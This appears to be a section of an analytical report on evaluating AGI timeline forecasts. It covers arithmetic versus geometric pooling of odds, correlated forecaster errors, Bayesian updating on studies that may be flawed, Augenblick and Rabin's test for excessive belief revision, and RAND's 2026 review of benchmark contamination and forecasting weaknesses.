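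The critics are right that the estimates are poorly supported. Davidson himself calls all four arguments fairly weak, and the mathematics reference class looks particularly weak now that AI has solved hundreds of open problems within months in 2026. The estimates are still useful as a rough starting point. None in the table reaches 30%, so anyone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 must be relying on evidence about AI itself, and a reader can ask what that evidence is.

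Davidson's method deliberately leaves out evidence of how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the omission more likely makes them too low.

### Pooling 10% and 70%

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and another gives it 70%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 40%. The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecasters' odds are 0.11 and 2.33, and the square root of their product is 0.51, which corresponds to a chance of about 34%.

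Taking the arithmetic mean of two forecasts makes sense if one forecaster's model is right, the other's is wrong, and the reader can't tell which. For example, one model might assume that better software alone can set off an intelligence explosion, and the other that limits on chips will prevent it. The geometric mean is easier to defend when both forecasters are judging similar evidence and each has made some mistakes.

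The geometric mean of the odds also responds much more strongly than the average to extreme confidence. If the cautious forecaster said 0.1% instead of 10%, the average would fall only to 35%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give less than 5%. Giving the 0.1% forecast that much influence is reasonable if the forecaster has good grounds for such confidence, but it is a serious error if they picked the number carelessly.

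The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both forecasters see evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035, and raise their forecasts from 10% and 70% to 25% and 87.5%. Pooling the new odds gives 60%, the same as updating the old pooled forecast of 34%. Averaging the new forecasts gives 56%, but updating the old average of 40% gives 67%. The mismatch disappears if the reader also doubles the second forecaster's weight relative to the first's, because the second had considered the evidence twice as likely to appear as the first had. Anyone who averages forecasts should therefore change the weights as results come in.

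Epoch AI averaged the probabilities from its five models and used the geometric mean of odds for people's judgments. It warned that the pooled dates depend on the weights, and even more on the method of pooling. If Epoch had weighted its five models equally, their combined chance of transformative AI by 2100 would have been 44% instead of 54%, and the median date would have moved from 2089 to after 2100.

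### Why ten forecasters may count as two

Pooling helps because different people's errors partly cancel out. Errors that everyone shares don't. If *n* forecasts are about equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are still worth slightly less than two.

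In Epoch's review, the models and the personal judgments overlapped. The review relied heavily on Cotra's biological anchors model, and it counted her later forecast as a personal judgment even though she derived it from that model. It also counted Karnofsky's forecast as a judgment, though he drew on several of the models. These two forecasts had 29% of the weight among the judgments, so some of the agreement between the two groups came from this overlap.

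Readers can also count the same piece of news more than once. Suppose METR's report on Anthropic is three times as likely if AI progress is fast as if it is slow. A reader who first thought fast progress was 20% likely should raise that to 43%. If they then treat AI Futures' new dates and a commentator's reaction as two more pieces of evidence of the same strength, they reach 87%, even though both were responses to METR's report.

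A forecast adds more evidence if it rests on something the others didn't use, such as productivity data or bond prices. Sarma and colleagues argue that the general shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models are independent methods. The methods differ, but the people using them saw the same AI systems come out and often read the same forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

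### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if progress is fast / chance of the evidence if progress is slow)

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress will be fast, or odds of 1 to 4. A study then finds a large speedup in AI research. The chance of that finding was 50% if progress will be fast and 5% if it will be slow, so it is ten times as likely under the fast view. The reader's odds therefore rise to 10 to 4, or about 71%.

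That assumes the study is sound. Suppose a flawed study would find a large speedup half the time, whichever view is right. The last column assumes that the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% under the fast view and 10% under the slow view, so the reader's forecast before the study was 20%.

| Chance that the study is flawed | How many times likelier under the fast view | Belief in the fast view | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
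|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 71% | 46% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 57% | 38% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 47% | 34% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% | 26% |

Even a 10% doubt about whether a study is sound nearly halves the strength of its evidence. If progress were slow, a sound study would rarely find a large speedup, so a flaw in the study becomes a serious rival explanation for that finding. Doubts of this size seem reasonable for METR's report on Anthropic, since outsiders can't read most of the evidence and METR considers a much smaller acceleration possible.

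In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most AI news is probably weak evidence. If a new benchmark record is 1.2 times as likely if the fast view is right as if it is wrong, it should raise a 20% belief in that view only to 23%. The findings suggest that people are more likely to underreact to strong evidence, such as AI's run of famous proofs in 2026.

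### Do frequent revisions discredit a forecaster?

A forecaster who expects to raise their estimate next month, with no offsetting chance of lowering it, should raise it now. A rational probability therefore shouldn't move in a predictable direction *on average*, though it can still move the same way most of the time. For example, the estimated chance of AGI by 2030 should usually fall slightly with each uneventful month, balanced by a small chance of a large rise.

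A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later over time without any mistake. If AGI always had a 5% chance of arriving in the next year, the median would always be about 13.5 years away. Someone who always forecasts AGI in 15 years therefore isn't necessarily irrational, although they could also be failing to learn from new evidence.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for excessive revision that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, because someone who changes their mind a lot should, on average, be learning a lot.

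For a question that starts at 50% and eventually gets an answer, expected movement is therefore 0.25. A rational forecaster can exceed that by chance, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that the probability of exceeding about 2.1 is less than 5%. Their calculations suggest that the true 5% cutoff is nearer 1.3, which would take about 21 swings of 25 percentage points to reach. They tested more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found, on average, 20% more movement than expected from rational forecasters. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others.

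Few published AI timelines give the probabilities the test needs. Cotra's 2020 model and 2022 update do, as Epoch AI records them.

| Transformative AI by | 2020 | 2022 | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% | 0.005 | −0.054 |
| 2050 | 47% | 60% | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 2100 | 78% | 97% | 0.036 | 0.143 |

The total movement of 0.058 is less than the total fall in uncertainty of 0.098, so there is no sign of excessive revision. But this is very little evidence, because the three rows reflect a single revision and Cotra had also come to think that less capable AI could be transformative. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 300 revisions of ten percentage points each.

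The AI Futures Project's changing medians can't be judged by this test. Augenblick and Rabin show that even wild swings in an expected value can be rational if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder in December 2025 covered nearly six decades, so a two-year shift in his median is relatively small. AI Futures has also changed the milestone it highlights between updates. If it published the probability of reaching one fixed milestone by the same few dates every quarter, others could apply the test, though one group would still need many years to produce enough data.

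Frequent revisions alone don't discredit a forecaster, but revisions that keep moving in the same direction are more suspicious. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in each of the last three surveys, although three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time if each were a coin toss. A reader who expects the next survey to give an earlier date should already be using that date. Checking for a pattern in revisions also can't show who is right. A forecaster can pass by barely revising while ignoring important evidence, or by responding rationally to misleading evidence.

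### What RAND's review found missing

The 2026 review of AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues explains why readers have to do so much of this weighing themselves. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, and no evidence shows whether computer scientists' knowledge of the technology or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for this question. The influential models come from a few small teams, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Such checking can find errors, as titotal's corrections to the *AI 2027* model show.

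The review also finds serious problems with benchmarks. Models often reach top scores on a test within months, and test questions have sometimes leaked into the training data. When researchers hid one of the answer options in a widely used exam, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who contributed didn't learn this until the company announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard and released a different version.

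Even accurate scores can be hard to turn into a date for AGI. An AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% require.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power, the scale of investment and forecasters' shift toward earlier dates for AGI as highly robust signals. They give specific dates and economic forecasts a low rating. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts AGI. The rating for the shift in dates seems too high, because so many of the forecasters rely on the same evidence.

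The review has the checking problem it describes. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that expert predictions of AI were indistinguishable from everyone else's, although in 2016 Grace had traced that conclusion to a spreadsheet mistake. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers checked every citation against its source. Those checks wouldn't have caught the mistake, because Armstrong and Sotala's paper does draw that conclusion.

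Forecasts can also change what they predict. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon may speed it up by attracting money and talent, or slow it down by prompting regulation. Gordon Moore thought his forecast about chips had become partly self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the forecast. If investors are funding data centers because they believe early AGI forecasts, the investment isn't independent evidence that those forecasts are right.

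Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which observations would make them revisit their plans. One of their examples is AI that can complete multi-week software projects on its own. If the trend METR reported in November continues, by spring 2027 the best models should complete two-week tasks about half the time.
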